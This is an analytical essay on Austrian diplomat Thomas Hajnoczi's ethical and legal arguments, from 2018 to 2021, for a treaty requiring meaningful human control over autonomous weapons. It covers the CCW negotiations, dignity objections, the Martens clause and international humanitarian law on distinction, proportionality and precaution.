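# Thomas Hajnoczi's ethical and legal case against letting machines decide whom to kill

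## Who Hajnoczi is, and where he made his case

Thomas Hajnoczi, a retired Austrian diplomat, argued that weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control are incompatible with international law and basic morality, and that states need a binding treaty to keep humans in charge. He made this case mainly between 2018 and 2021, first as head of the disarmament department in Austria's foreign ministry and then shortly after leaving that post. Few European governments wanted such a treaty when Austria began to call for one.

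### The weapons and the rules

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without a further human decision. Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a 'Killer Robots' Treaty* (2024) similarly gives a short definition based on the use of force in response to sensor processing rather than human input. Campaigners call these weapons killer robots, while diplomats use the abbreviation LAWS, for lethal autonomous weapons systems.

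Some weapons already work this way within narrow limits. Warships carry a gun called the Phalanx, which a crew can set to scan the horizon for incoming missiles and fire on its own. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* compares it with a drone that circles over an area and dives into the first radar emitter it detects. According to CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, Britain and Israel were already using missiles and drones that attack a radar, vehicle or ship without a human command triggering the immediate decision to fire.

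Critics worry more about a machine that picks out people in a place full of civilians. At a webinar where Hajnoczi also spoke, Frank Sauer, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich, gave the example of a gun turret on a robotic tank in a city. He said a navy frigate's combat system can run by itself for brief periods on an uncluttered sea and still count as under human control, but the turret would need a human behind every step. *AI on the Battlefield* (2021), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), summarises the webinar.

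Specialists call selecting a target and attacking it the critical functions. No one in this debate objects to a military vehicle that steers itself. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, then coordinator of the campaign against killer robots, explained in her *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) that the engineers and scientists in the campaign wanted any definition to stick to the critical functions, so that a treaty would not disrupt civilian uses of autonomy.

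Humans have meaningful control over a weapon when they have enough understanding, judgement and power to intervene that the decision to use force remains theirs. Even people who want a treaty disagree about how much is enough. Lucy Suchman of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, held that humans must deliberate about a target before every attack, according to an account of a 2018 panel by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Sauer asked for less, holding that control need not be direct and that designers can build some of it into the weapon, provided that the operator can foresee the weapon's effects and that its performance can always be traced to a human agent. A ship's gun set to fire at will would seem to fail Suchman's test but can pass Sauer's. A treaty that demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it would therefore settle little of this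 disagreement.

Most of Hajnoczi's legal premises come from international humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of war. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take care to spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful.

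Governments have argued over autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members have discussed the issue since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Any interested state may attend, along with UN agencies, the Red Cross and registered campaign groups. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, counted 84 states at the April 2018 meeting. The group discusses the issue and reports to the annual meeting of the treaty's members, which decides the group's next mandate.

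### From landmines to autonomous weapons

Hajnoczi was born in 1955, took a doctorate in law in Vienna and began his diplomatic career in disarmament in 1978. He first headed the ministry's disarmament department in the 1990s, before becoming ambassador to Norway in 1999. The European Leadership Network's profile, *Thomas Hajnoczi*, credits him with leading Austria's delegations to the negotiations that produced the convention banning anti-personnel landmines and, much later, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. He was president of the landmine convention in 2017, the year states adopted the nuclear treaty.

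By then he was Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva. He took up the post in April 2013, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to Director-General* (2013), a year before the CCW talks on autonomous weapons began. He had left by December 2017, when UN Geneva announced his successor in *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2017).

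His second term as head of the disarmament department is harder to date, but it most likely ran from around the start of 2018 until some point in 2021. Alexander Kmentt ran the department from 2011 to 2016 and again from 2021, according to UN Geneva's notice about him, *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2025), and Hajnoczi was still in Geneva in 2017. Hajnoczi was certainly director in February 2020, and VCDNP described him as a former director in October 2021.

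The landmine and nuclear treaties suggest how Hajnoczi was used to arguing. Supporters of both started from what the weapon does to people, and only then asked whether any military purpose could justify it. Medact, a health charity, noted his prominent part in the diplomatic initiative on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, which led to the 2017 treaty. Years later, aged 67, he still argued this way in an interview for Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Hiroshima Voices*, saying that nuclear weapons harm civilians and bring no military benefit such as territory. He also recalled the testimony that Setsuko Thurlow, a survivor of the atomic bombing, had given at one of the negotiating meetings.

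Autonomous weapons fit this pattern less well. When Hajnoczi took up the subject, no survivor like Setsuko Thurlow could testify to the harm. He had to argue before it happened, because "once they are introduced onto the battlefield, it might be too late," as he told the UN panel in 2018. The military benefit is also harder to deny. Sauer, who favours human control, told the 2021 webinar that autonomy lets a weapon keep operating when the enemy has cut its communications, and removes the delay between an operator's command and the machine's response. Hajnoczi's case against autonomous weapons therefore relies much more on principle than his nuclear argument did, drawing on what a machine is and what the law expects of whoever decides to attack.

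### Austria and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental groups, keeps a list of states that call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Austria joined the list on 9 April 2018, the opening day of that month's GGE meeting. China, Colombia and Djibouti joined on the last day, and the four additions took the total from 22 to 26.

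Austria was the only European Union member among the 26 states, 14 of which were Latin American. Belgium, France, Germany, Spain and Sweden were on another of the Campaign's lists, which named about a dozen states that opposed any new law on the subject. The count of 26 also overstates support for a full ban, because it includes China, which told the Campaign that it would ban the use of such weapons but not their development or production.

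According to Wareham, Austria was among the states that used the April meeting to call for treaty negotiations, which CCW members would approve that November. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any such negotiation. The Campaign urged states to be explicit that humans must have meaningful control over the critical functions "and for each individual attack". When Hajnoczi described Austria's proposal to the UN General Assembly that October, he asked for human control over critical functions without adding the condition about individual attacks. The two demands are close, since a duty to keep weapons under control rules out weapons that nobody controls, but the Campaign's is stricter and nearer to Suchman's idea of control than to Sauer's.

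Despite this difference, Austria's mission to the UN and the Campaign held a joint panel on retaining meaningful human control in New York on 17 October 2018, alongside the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. Hajnoczi and Wareham co-chaired it. According to UNODA, Hajnoczi opened by saying that machines with the autonomy to end human life raise issues of disarmament, ethics and human rights. All three panellists were critics of the weapons: Suchman, Branka Marijan of the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, and Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association. Wareham then suggested that sympathetic governments speak up in the First Committee, support a negotiating mandate in the CCW and adopt policies at home. Austria was already doing the first two. Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018) records that diplomats from Brazil, Ecuador, France,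 New Zealand and Portugal were among those who attended, so at least one government that had rejected a treaty in April was represented.

Austria continued the effort after Hajnoczi left. It hosted an international conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024. On 6 November 2025 the First Committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to adopt a resolution that Austria had submitted with 30 co-sponsors. The resolution calls on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", in the words of Stop Killer Robots (2025). Negotiations had still not begun seven years after Austria first asked for them.

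### What he said, and when

There are few statements on autonomous weapons from Hajnoczi himself. The earliest trace is in the programme for a day of talks in German on the legal questions such weapons raise, University of Graz's *Seminar Rechtsfragen autonomer Waffensysteme* (2015). It lists him, as ambassador in Geneva, as speaking on 9 October 2015 about the state of the CCW negotiations, but includes none of his argument.

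The record of his case properly begins three years later in New York, where he spoke for Austria in the First Committee's general debate on 8 October 2018. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2018* (2018) lists him as the speaker. In an extract published by the Campaign, Hajnoczi told the committee that it is not acceptable for autonomous systems to "target and attack without human intervention", and that states had to act before facts overtook diplomacy. Eleven days later, The New York Times ended an article on the prospects for a ban with a remark from him. In the remark, which the Campaign quotes, he objects to delegating the decision to kill to a machine that has neither moral judgement nor mercy.

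Hajnoczi gave his fullest statement on 20 February 2020 at the Rio Seminar, a meeting on autonomous weapons in Brazil. He concluded that distinction, proportionality and precaution each need human judgement. He then discussed ethics, the unpredictability of machine learning and the limits of states' reviews of their own new weapons, and ended with the proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile to negotiate a new CCW protocol. This is his only text long enough for a reader to follow the argument from premise to conclusion. He spoke as director of his department and switched between "I" and "we", so his personal view can't always be separated from his government's position.

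For that reason the VCDNP webinar of 20 October 2021 matters more than its length suggests. Hajnoczi no longer held the post but made substantially the same case, so he was evidently not just reading out instructions in 2020. He said that compliance with the three rules requires human judgement, that humans cannot predict a "black box", and that nobody can delegate responsibility to a machine. He also complained that the consensus rule in Geneva yields only the lowest common denominator. The source for the 2021 talk is the host's summary, not a transcript, so it is better evidence of his views than of his wording.

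Austria's delegation said a good deal more in these years than Hajnoczi did under his own name. For the GGE session of August 2018, Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the speaker only as "Austria (Mr.)". The heading of the statement that Austria (2019) made to the group the following March names only the country. Even in October 2018, a woman whom the list does not name gave Austria's later speeches to the First Committee. Hajnoczi's department probably drafted or approved much of this material, but that is not enough to attribute it to him.

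From here on, therefore, "Hajnoczi argued" refers only to statements that a source ascribes to him by name. If Austria's delegation made an argument without a named speaker, it counts as Austria's, even if it sounds like his. Arguments made by campaigners, scholars and the Red Cross remain theirs, even if they spoke alongside him. For example, Marijan's warning at the joint panel that autonomous weapons would "make war cheaper" is hers, although he chaired the panel. In Rio, he quoted the Red Cross on how limits of time, place and task make a weapon more predictable, and said he agreed, so that argument counts as his too.

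## The moral argument: human dignity and the decision to kill

Hajnoczi stated his moral objection most directly to The New York Times in October 2018. In remarks quoted by Stop Killer Robots, he said that using a fully autonomous weapon is "delegating the decision to kill to a machine", and that machines lack "any measure of moral judgment or mercy". In Rio in February 2020, he said that leaving the choice of targets and the decision to attack to a machine was "more than problematic", both legally and ethically.

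These remarks skip some steps. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Killing a person requires a moral decision.
2. Only a moral agent, meaning someone who can understand moral reasons and act on them, can make a moral decision.
3. A machine is not a moral agent.
4. Therefore people may not delegate the decision to kill to a machine.

Hajnoczi came close to stating the third premise and the conclusion. The first two premises are a reconstruction, but his argument needs them, because a machine's lack of moral judgement is an objection only if killing requires moral judgement. He did not use the word "dignity" in the newspaper remarks or in Rio. Others added it, along with a claim about the victim that is in neither text.

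The argument also has a gap, because somebody always switches the weapon on. A commander could accept all three premises and answer that activating the weapon was the moral decision, which the machine then carried out. The first premise rules out this reply only if it requires a human decision about the particular attack, and it is hard to say how specific that decision must be.

### Three different wrongs

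Critics of autonomous weapons have three wrongs in mind, which they often run together.

One argument is that killing people with autonomous weapons wrongs the victims. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told CCW delegates in 2016 that such weapons reduce people to objects, "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) quotes this in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), its report on a meeting of experts, and explains the underlying idea that how people die in war matters as well as whether they die. On this view, killing with such a weapon wrongs even an enemy soldier who is correctly identified and may lawfully be attacked.

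Another is damage to the side that does the killing. In his 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, Heyns argued that a human must make each decision to use lethal force and bear moral responsibility for the lives lost. He pointed out that the UN's founders included people who had made the central military decisions of the world wars. A country that hands such decisions to machines may lose the pressure to avoid another war that comes from bearing this responsibility, whether or not the victims suffer any special indignity.

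The last argument is that mercy would be lost in practice. A soldier who may lawfully shoot can still decide not to, but the ICRC notes that an autonomous weapon attacks whenever a target's signature matches its programming. This argument is a prediction about behaviour, so evidence could refute it. Engineers might build a machine that holds its fire more often than soldiers do.

Hajnoczi's word "mercy" fits this practical worry, while his phrase about delegating the decision sounds like an objection of principle. He probably meant both, but they need separate defences because a better machine might remove the practical worry without answering the objection of principle.

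### What the Martens clause can do

Hajnoczi looked to the Martens clause to give his moral argument legal force, because a moral argument alone does not bind a government that disagrees with it. Under this clause, established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people in cases that no treaty covers. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock between large and small powers over the rights of occupying armies. It now appears in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and the preamble to the CCW. Hajnoczi told the Rio meeting that humanity and public conscience provide the legal framework for ethical concerns about autonomous weapons.

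Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. *Heed the Call*, which Human Rights Watch (2018) published with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sets out three readings. The narrowest is that the clause only serves as a reminder that customary law still binds states on matters treaties don't cover. The broadest is that humanity and public conscience are independent legal standards, and a weapon that violates either is unlawful. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, that they should guide the interpretation of existing rules when there is doubt.

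In Rio, Hajnoczi left the choice between these readings open. He named the dictates of public conscience as an example of customary law with which weapons must comply, which suggests the broad reading. But he also observed that states interpret those dictates differently, and concluded that a specific new rule was necessary. Calling for a new rule is safer than relying on the broad reading, because a government that rejects that reading can deny that the clause forbids anything.

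Hajnoczi's own precedent supports the same conclusion. In the 1990s the ICRC appealed to the "conscience of humanity" against lasers designed to blind soldiers, and in 1995 CCW members adopted a protocol pre-emptively banning them. The appeal to conscience gave states a reason to prohibit the weapons, but they still had to adopt a protocol to do so.

Public conscience is also difficult to measure. Human Rights Watch cites a 2013 survey in which 55 percent of Americans opposed the trend towards using fully autonomous weapons, rising to 73 percent among serving military personnel. The military figure is striking, but the overall figure is a modest majority in one country, and Human Rights Watch itself cautions that question wording can influence the answers.

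### Heyns, the campaigners and the Red Cross

Heyns's 2013 report contains the earliest and most careful version of the moral argument among those that bear on Hajnoczi's. Heyns wrote that even if robots could obey the laws of war and save lives on average, it might still be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, and if so, "no other consideration can justify" their use. He added that machines lack "morality and mortality". Yet he asked states only for a moratorium, as the campaign group Article 36 recorded in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013).

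Human Rights Watch puts more weight on psychology. It argues that compassion gives people a motive to spare others and that legal and ethical judgement gives them the means, while a machine has neither. The ICRC is more cautious. It wants a close link between what the user intends and what the weapon does, and says that ethical concerns could "perhaps" rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people. Campaigners reduced the argument to a rule. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), proposes "machines shall not decide to kill" as the core of a convention.

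Some of the borrowing is documented. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC quote Heyns by name, and the Campaign circulated a synopsis of his report that repeats the line about morality and mortality (Stop Killer Robots, 2013). Austria was one of 20 states that spoke when the Human Rights Council debated the report on 30 May 2013, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013). Hajnoczi had arrived in Geneva as ambassador the month before.

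The Rio speech is better evidence that Hajnoczi drew on Heyns's work. In it, he said that the Martens clause "demands the application of 'the principle of humanity' in armed conflict", which is almost word for word a sentence from Heyns's United Nations report. His remark that proportionality requires "distinctively human judgement" also matches the report. He did not credit Heyns. He or a colleague almost certainly drafted the speech from the report, or from a text that had copied it.

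The phrase "moral judgment or mercy" in his newspaper remarks closely resembles the pairing of judgement and compassion in *Heed the Call*, which had appeared two months earlier, but there is no evidence that he took it from there. According to the ICRC, more than 30 states had by then raised such ethical concerns at CCW meetings. He quoted the Red Cross in Rio, but on predictability, not dignity.

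### Mines, shells and missiles

Hajnoczi helped to ban landmines, but they are an awkward precedent for his moral argument. Whoever lays a mine knows where it is but not who will step on it, or when. The ICRC calls this a primitive form of delegating the decision to kill, and Heyns counted it among the reasons for the landmine ban. If they are right, even a weapon with no computer in it can violate the first premise, so the moral problem does not depend on artificial intelligence. But when the Red Cross campaigned against mines, it spoke of "landmine carnage" and "appalling humanitarian consequences", which are objections to the harm mines do rather than to delegating the decision. The ban therefore supports Hajnoczi's conclusion more than the moral reason he gives for it.

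Long-range artillery raises the opposite problem, because a gunner may never see the people a shell kills, let alone consider each of them as an individual. Human Rights Watch says that a killer must take account of the worth of the individual victim, a standard that most artillery fire would fail. The first premise must be weaker than this, or it would condemn much of ordinary warfare.

The ICRC offers a more workable test. With an ordinary weapon, a human chooses a specific target or group of targets. The user of an autonomous weapon supplies a description, such as a type of armoured vehicle, along with an area and a period of time, and does not know exactly what the weapon will attack, where or when. A shell passes this test, unlike a mine, but the difference is one of degree. A weapon that searches one field for two minutes is close to a shell, while one that searches a province for a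 week is much more like a mine. Hajnoczi's demand for meaningful human control suits this range of cases better than a flat rule against delegation would, but it sets no point on that scale at which control is lost.

Hajnoczi's moral argument does not cover a weapon that attacks only incoming missiles, because such a weapon does not decide to kill anybody. Some of his legal language is broader. In Rio he gave weapons "with autonomy in critical functions" as an example of weapons that are unlawful by design, and a ship's missile defence has that autonomy. Later in the speech he limited the charge to weapons without meaningful human control, which is the only version his moral argument can support. Even then, attacks on objects can't always be separated from attacks on people, since a weapon aimed at a vehicle or a ship may kill everyone inside.

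### Machines that might behave better than soldiers

A cruel soldier satisfies all the premises because the soldier is a moral agent who makes a decision, however vicious, but a machine that kills fewer innocent people does not. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, bases the case for such machines on this contrast in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. The US Army helped fund the work.

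Arkin writes that humanity has "a rather dismal record in ethical behavior in the battlefield". Troops commit atrocities out of revenge, frustration or bad training, or because they have learned to despise the enemy. A robot need not feel fear or anger, and because it need not protect itself, it can wait until the target is certain. Designers might also build robots without the human habit of bending new information to fit an existing belief, which he says probably contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If robots came to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, using them might even be a moral duty.

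Arkin qualifies this heavily. His group had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he expected success in narrow situations, "not soon and not easily". He supported Heyns's call for a moratorium. He also grants that these systems have no moral agency, so he and Hajnoczi agree on the third premise. They disagree about the first, because Arkin thinks a robot can do without a human's full moral faculties if it protects civilians better.

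Heyns had already conceded that robots would not usually act from panic or spite, do not rape, and can "shoot second". But he argued that soldiers sometimes show more grace than the law demands, whereas a machine built to meet the legal minimum can never rise above it. The ICRC adds that claims about sparing civilians lack supporting evidence and depend on the circumstances, while the concern about dignity applies whatever the circumstances. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* similarly advises campaigners to lead with dignity, because engineers may one day build machines that can tell soldiers from civilians.

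Arkin has the stronger argument about mercy. Human Rights Watch cites research on soldiers' deep reluctance to kill, and Arkin cites the long history of atrocities, but neither shows how the lives soldiers spare compare with the lives they take unlawfully, which is what matters. Heyns's position still stands as a matter of principle, but anyone who holds it must accept that, if Arkin turns out to be right, some civilians will die whom a machine would have spared, and those civilians have dignity too. Heyns openly acknowledged this when he called the matter "an overriding consideration". Hajnoczi did not have to address it in Rio, because he doubted that the machines could obey the law.

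### Does the manner of killing matter?

Some philosophers doubt that dignity belongs in the argument. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018) lists Birnbacher, Pop and Saxton among the critics of relying on it, and Horowitz, in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, leaves open whether delegating the decision to kill inherently undermines dignity. Such doubts are understandable, because a soldier killed by a shell gets no more individual consideration than one killed by a robot, and suffers no less.

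Heyns's best reply is an analogy with the courts. Legal systems avoid trying people in their absence, even when the verdict would be correct, because important decisions about a person call for human contact. The analogy shows that a process can matter apart from its result, but not quite that it matters here, since a human gunner doesn't give an enemy a hearing before firing either.

*The 'Killer Robots' Are Us*, an essay in The New York Times, objects to the word "delegating". It argues that a killer robot carries out the intentions of the people who designed it, wrote its software and sent it to war, so it raises the same deep moral issues as conventional warfare. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines the robot as a rival decision-maker, but a weaker one to the ICRC's point that those people's intentions are too general to cover each attack.

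The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) raises two practical difficulties. First, even if these weapons violate dignity, the violation will often be invisible. This doesn't make it less wrong, but it is harder to build a movement around than the visible injuries of survivors that supporters of the landmine ban used. Second, the article suggests that dignity may look like a Western and individualistic idea, noting that China's submission to the GGE contained essentially all of the Red Cross's objections except this one. Human Rights Watch points out, however, that the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights explicitly protects dignity. Hajnoczi was less open to this criticism than most because he appealed in Rio to values "shared by all civilizations".

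### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Austria made dignity an explicit part of its position after Hajnoczi had left. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, Austria (2024) proposed prohibiting weapons that target people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person", and regulating other autonomous weapons so that humans keep meaningful control. Under this wording, a state could argue that its weapon targets people in a manner that does not violate their dignity.

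Campaigners closed that gap when the General Assembly met on autonomous weapons in May 2025. Stop Killer Robots (2025) called for a ban on all systems that target people, and described their use as "digital dehumanisation", in which a machine senses a person as a collection of data points. It added that biased data would put marginalised groups at particular risk. Better data might reduce that risk, but the objection to dehumanisation would remain. Wareham restated the case under the Martens clause in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

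The philosopher Peter Asaro went furthest, in ICRAC's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025). He said that any life lost through an algorithm's decision is by definition taken arbitrarily, and that all of humanity loses dignity with the victim. He would still let regulated weapons attack occupied tanks, because the aim is then to remove a threat and not to kill a person. A critic could reply that soldiers on foot are threats too, and that the distinction would matter little to the tank's crew. Asaro also quoted draft text from the GGE's chair under which a human would have to assess "legal obligations and ethical considerations". That wording would ensure human moral judgement without requiring states to agree on what dignity means.

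Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* during the CCW's review conference in November 2026. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the conference ended without a mandate for a treaty after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

The figure of 98 is weaker evidence of public conscience than it seems. Human Rights Watch had already counted more than 100 states in favour of a binding instrument in July 2018, presumably by a looser method, so the new total does not show that support has strengthened. A state may also want a treaty without accepting the dignity argument. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously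 exposed, a reason for a treaty that Arkin could share.

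## The legal argument: human judgement and predictable weapons

Hajnoczi's legal argument requires less agreement than his moral one, because a government that dismisses everything he said about mercy must still obey the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution. In Rio he argued that nobody can obey those rules without human judgement, and that weapons that remove this judgement are therefore unlawful.

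The speech appears in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), published by FUNAG, a foundation of Brazil's foreign ministry. Long stretches of it repeat almost word for word a statement that Austria's delegation made to the GGE in March 2019, so Austria had made the argument before it was recorded as Hajnoczi's. Kayser and Beck (2019) quote that statement in *Convergence?*, a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace group PAX.

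### Two questions about a weapon

He started from the point that states and humans are subjects of law and machines are not, so nobody can outsource a legal obligation to a machine. Few governments in Geneva would disagree, but less follows from this than he suggested. If the law binds the commander, the commander must make sure that the attack is lawful, but a duty to judge each target personally would have to come from the three rules.

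Hajnoczi distinguished weapons that are unlawful by design from unlawful uses of lawful weapons. A weapon is unlawful by design if it cannot comply with the three rules, and states must not develop such a weapon. A rifle, for example, is a lawful weapon, but using it to shoot a prisoner is a crime. He added that lethality is not an established legal criterion, since a weapon that kills may comply with the law.

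Karl Chang, a Pentagon lawyer who spoke later the same day, gave an example that makes the question about design hard to apply. If an operator chooses a particular tank and fires a missile at it, the US military calls the missile semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same missile to circle over an area and attack any tanks it finds, the military calls it autonomous. The hardware is identical, so a lawyer can't tell which it is from the design alone. The legal assessment of weapons like this therefore depends almost entirely on the question about use.

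### Soldiers who can no longer fight

Hajnoczi gave two reasons to doubt that machines could meet the legal requirement of distinction. He was concerned about the accuracy, bias and availability of data in a conflict, and he thought it wrong in itself to let a machine choose targets. Better technology could resolve the concern about data, and he admitted that future progress is hard to assess. The second reason is part of his moral argument and does not show that a machine would misidentify anybody.

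His best point concerns fighters who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) lists them as anyone who is in the enemy's power, is defenceless because of unconsciousness, shipwreck, wounds or sickness, or has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. A camera system might be trained to recognise a white flag, but telling whether a man lying beside a rifle is unconscious or taking aim is much harder, and the answer can change within seconds. Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School, who spoke just before Hajnoczi, noted that people often rely on gestures and tone of voice to judge another person's intentions.

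The law also requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one, as the ICRC (2019) reminded the GGE. Image-recognition software typically reports a degree of confidence, but the rule doesn't specify what percentage counts as doubt, so somebody would have to decide that in advance.

It can also be hard to judge whether an object is a lawful target. Kathleen Lawand, head of the ICRC's arms unit, told the Rio meeting that a bridge is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action at the time and destroying it offers a definite advantage. A weapon programmed to attack bridges would attack them without making that judgement. An enemy tank is different because it is military by nature.

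Hajnoczi's argument from distinction is therefore strong for people and for buildings with civilian uses, but weak for missiles, warships and tanks. Michael Biontino of the German Foreign Office similarly thought that distinguishing targets and weighing collateral damage in a cluttered setting on land was "technically quite an impossible task" for a machine at present, but that compliance in the air and at sea might be realistic.

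### One hour between launch and attack

Hajnoczi said that the human judgement of proportionality must remain valid for as long as the weapon is in use. He concluded that there must be "an immediate temporal link" between the assessment and the attack.

An invented example illustrates his point. At two o'clock a commander launches a weapon to find and destroy a military truck in a district. The truck is taking ammunition to a nearby battle and the streets are empty, so the commander expects little harm to civilians and judges the attack proportionate. By the time the weapon finds the truck at three o'clock, a market has opened around it and 200 people are in the street.

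The truck is still a military objective, and the weapon has identified it correctly. But the only person who weighed the expected harm assumed an empty street, and an attack now could well be disproportionate. The rule of precaution requires the attacker to cancel if this becomes apparent. A commander with a video link and a way to abort can do that. Without a link, nobody would see that the street had changed, and the commander might even claim to have broken no rule at three o'clock.

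The ICRC's answer to that excuse is that using a weapon nobody can call off would probably be unlawful if circumstances are reasonably likely to change enough to make the attack unlawful. On that view, the commander made the mistake at two o'clock. Hajnoczi did not state such a rule explicitly, but his argument needs one like it, because a duty to cancel an attack achieves nothing if armies may choose weapons that make cancelling impossible.

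An engineer might propose a sensor that stops the weapon from firing if anyone is within 100 metres of the truck. This would protect the market, and the commander could say that the original judgement covered every situation in which the weapon could fire. But the sensor would not detect that the battle had ended at half past two and the truck no longer mattered much. The commander could deal with that by setting the weapon to shut off after 20 minutes. With enough limits of this kind, a judgement made in advance might stay valid until the attack.

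So "immediate" is too strong. A long-range cruise missile can also fly for an hour, and no one concludes that all such missiles are unlawful. Lawand asked only that assessments be "reasonably proximate in time", because the facts are more likely to change over a longer gap, especially in populated areas. The acceptable gap may range from under five minutes in a market town to an hour on an empty sea. Amanda Wall, a State Department lawyer, opposed a rule on human control but acknowledged that even an attack on an authorised target can be "unintended" if circumstances change significantly after the authorisation.

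### The passage from the Red Cross

A commander cannot judge an attack in advance without knowing roughly what the weapon will do. Hajnoczi therefore called predictability and reliability crucial, and quoted the ICRC's view that "setting boundaries—or operational constraints" on an autonomous system can make it more predictable. These boundaries apply to its task, the time it operates, the area it moves over and its environment.

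Hajnoczi or his department must have taken the quotation from an ICRC text earlier than *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). That report contains a very similar sentence, but the wording differs, and the ICRC didn't publish it until August 2019. Kayser and Beck show that Austria was already using the quotation in March. The source was perhaps a working paper of November 2018, *The Element of Human Control*, which the August report cites for much the same list of limits.

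The ICRC was less hopeful about these limits than the quotation suggests. In the same week of March 2019, it told the GGE that operational constraints alone "will generally not be sufficient" for compliance with IHL, because real conflicts are so unpredictable. It also wanted people to supervise the weapon and be able to stop it. Hajnoczi did not misrepresent the ICRC, since he demanded human control as well, but anyone who heard only the quotation might think that limits on time and area would solve most of the problem.

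### Unpredictable, unreliable and unexplained

The ICRC's August report separates reliability from predictability, which diplomats often mention together. Reliability concerns how often a weapon fails to work as intended, while predictability concerns what will happen when someone uses it in particular circumstances. A landmine that explodes whenever enough weight presses on it is extremely reliable, but whoever lays it can't predict who its victims will be. A drone that hunts for radars has a milder form of the same weakness, because there may be civilians near whichever radar it finds.

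Machine learning adds another difficulty, because the system derives a model from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, and often nobody can say why it produced a particular answer. Austria's delegation raised this "black box" problem in another statement of March 2019, for which no speaker is named. It objected that humans can't explain the system's choices, and said that those choices must be "retraceable and comprehensible". According to VCDNP's summary, Hajnoczi complained in 2021 that humans cannot *predict* the system.

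The objection that nobody can explain a weapon's decisions is different from the objection that nobody can predict them. Anyone can explain how a landmine works, but that doesn't make its victims predictable. A system that nobody can explain might still identify tanks correctly in 99 tests out of 100. Hajnoczi's objection is about prediction, which is more useful to his legal argument because the law on attacks depends more directly on it. Explanation still matters, because without it nobody knows when the system will fail. The ICRC describes research in which small stickers on a stop sign made image-recognition software for cars misread it as a speed limit sign. In war, the enemy would constantly look for such tricks.

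The Austrian delegation also explained that data from wars is poor because fighting interrupts communications and leaves little time to document anything, the situation keeps changing, and the parties have reasons to withhold information even after hostilities end. Software trained on such data may be biased, and if it keeps learning, it can multiply its mistakes. For example, if it mistakes a baker's van for an army van and then treats the van as a correct example, it becomes more likely to attack other bakers' vans.

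For this reason, the delegation called it unacceptable for self-learning systems to change their target profiles, the descriptions of what they attack. The legal case for this is very strong, because a commander who approves an attack on targets that fit one description has not judged an attack on targets that fit another. The ICRC considers any weapon that can change how it functions after deployment unlawful. But this argument applies to only one kind of software. Most civilian systems stop learning before use, and a weapon could do the same. According to the ICRC's August report, existing autonomous weapons generally use simple fixed rules and do not learn.

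Even a low error rate matters when an army uses a weapon many times. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon picks the wrong target in 1 percent of its attacks and that the attacks are independent. The chance of no errors in 200 attacks is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent, so the chance of at least one error is about 87 percent. The average number of errors in 200 attacks is two.

This calculation does not show that machines are worse than people, since soldiers with the same error rate would produce the same result. But it assumes that errors are independent, which is less likely to be true of machines, because copies of one program share its faults. Suppose a weapon errs only in a certain kind of dust, where it gets every target wrong, and one operation in 100 takes place in such dust. Its average error rate is still 1 percent. An operation of 200 attacks then has only a 1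 percent chance of any error, but if it takes place in the dust, all 200 attacks hit the wrong target.

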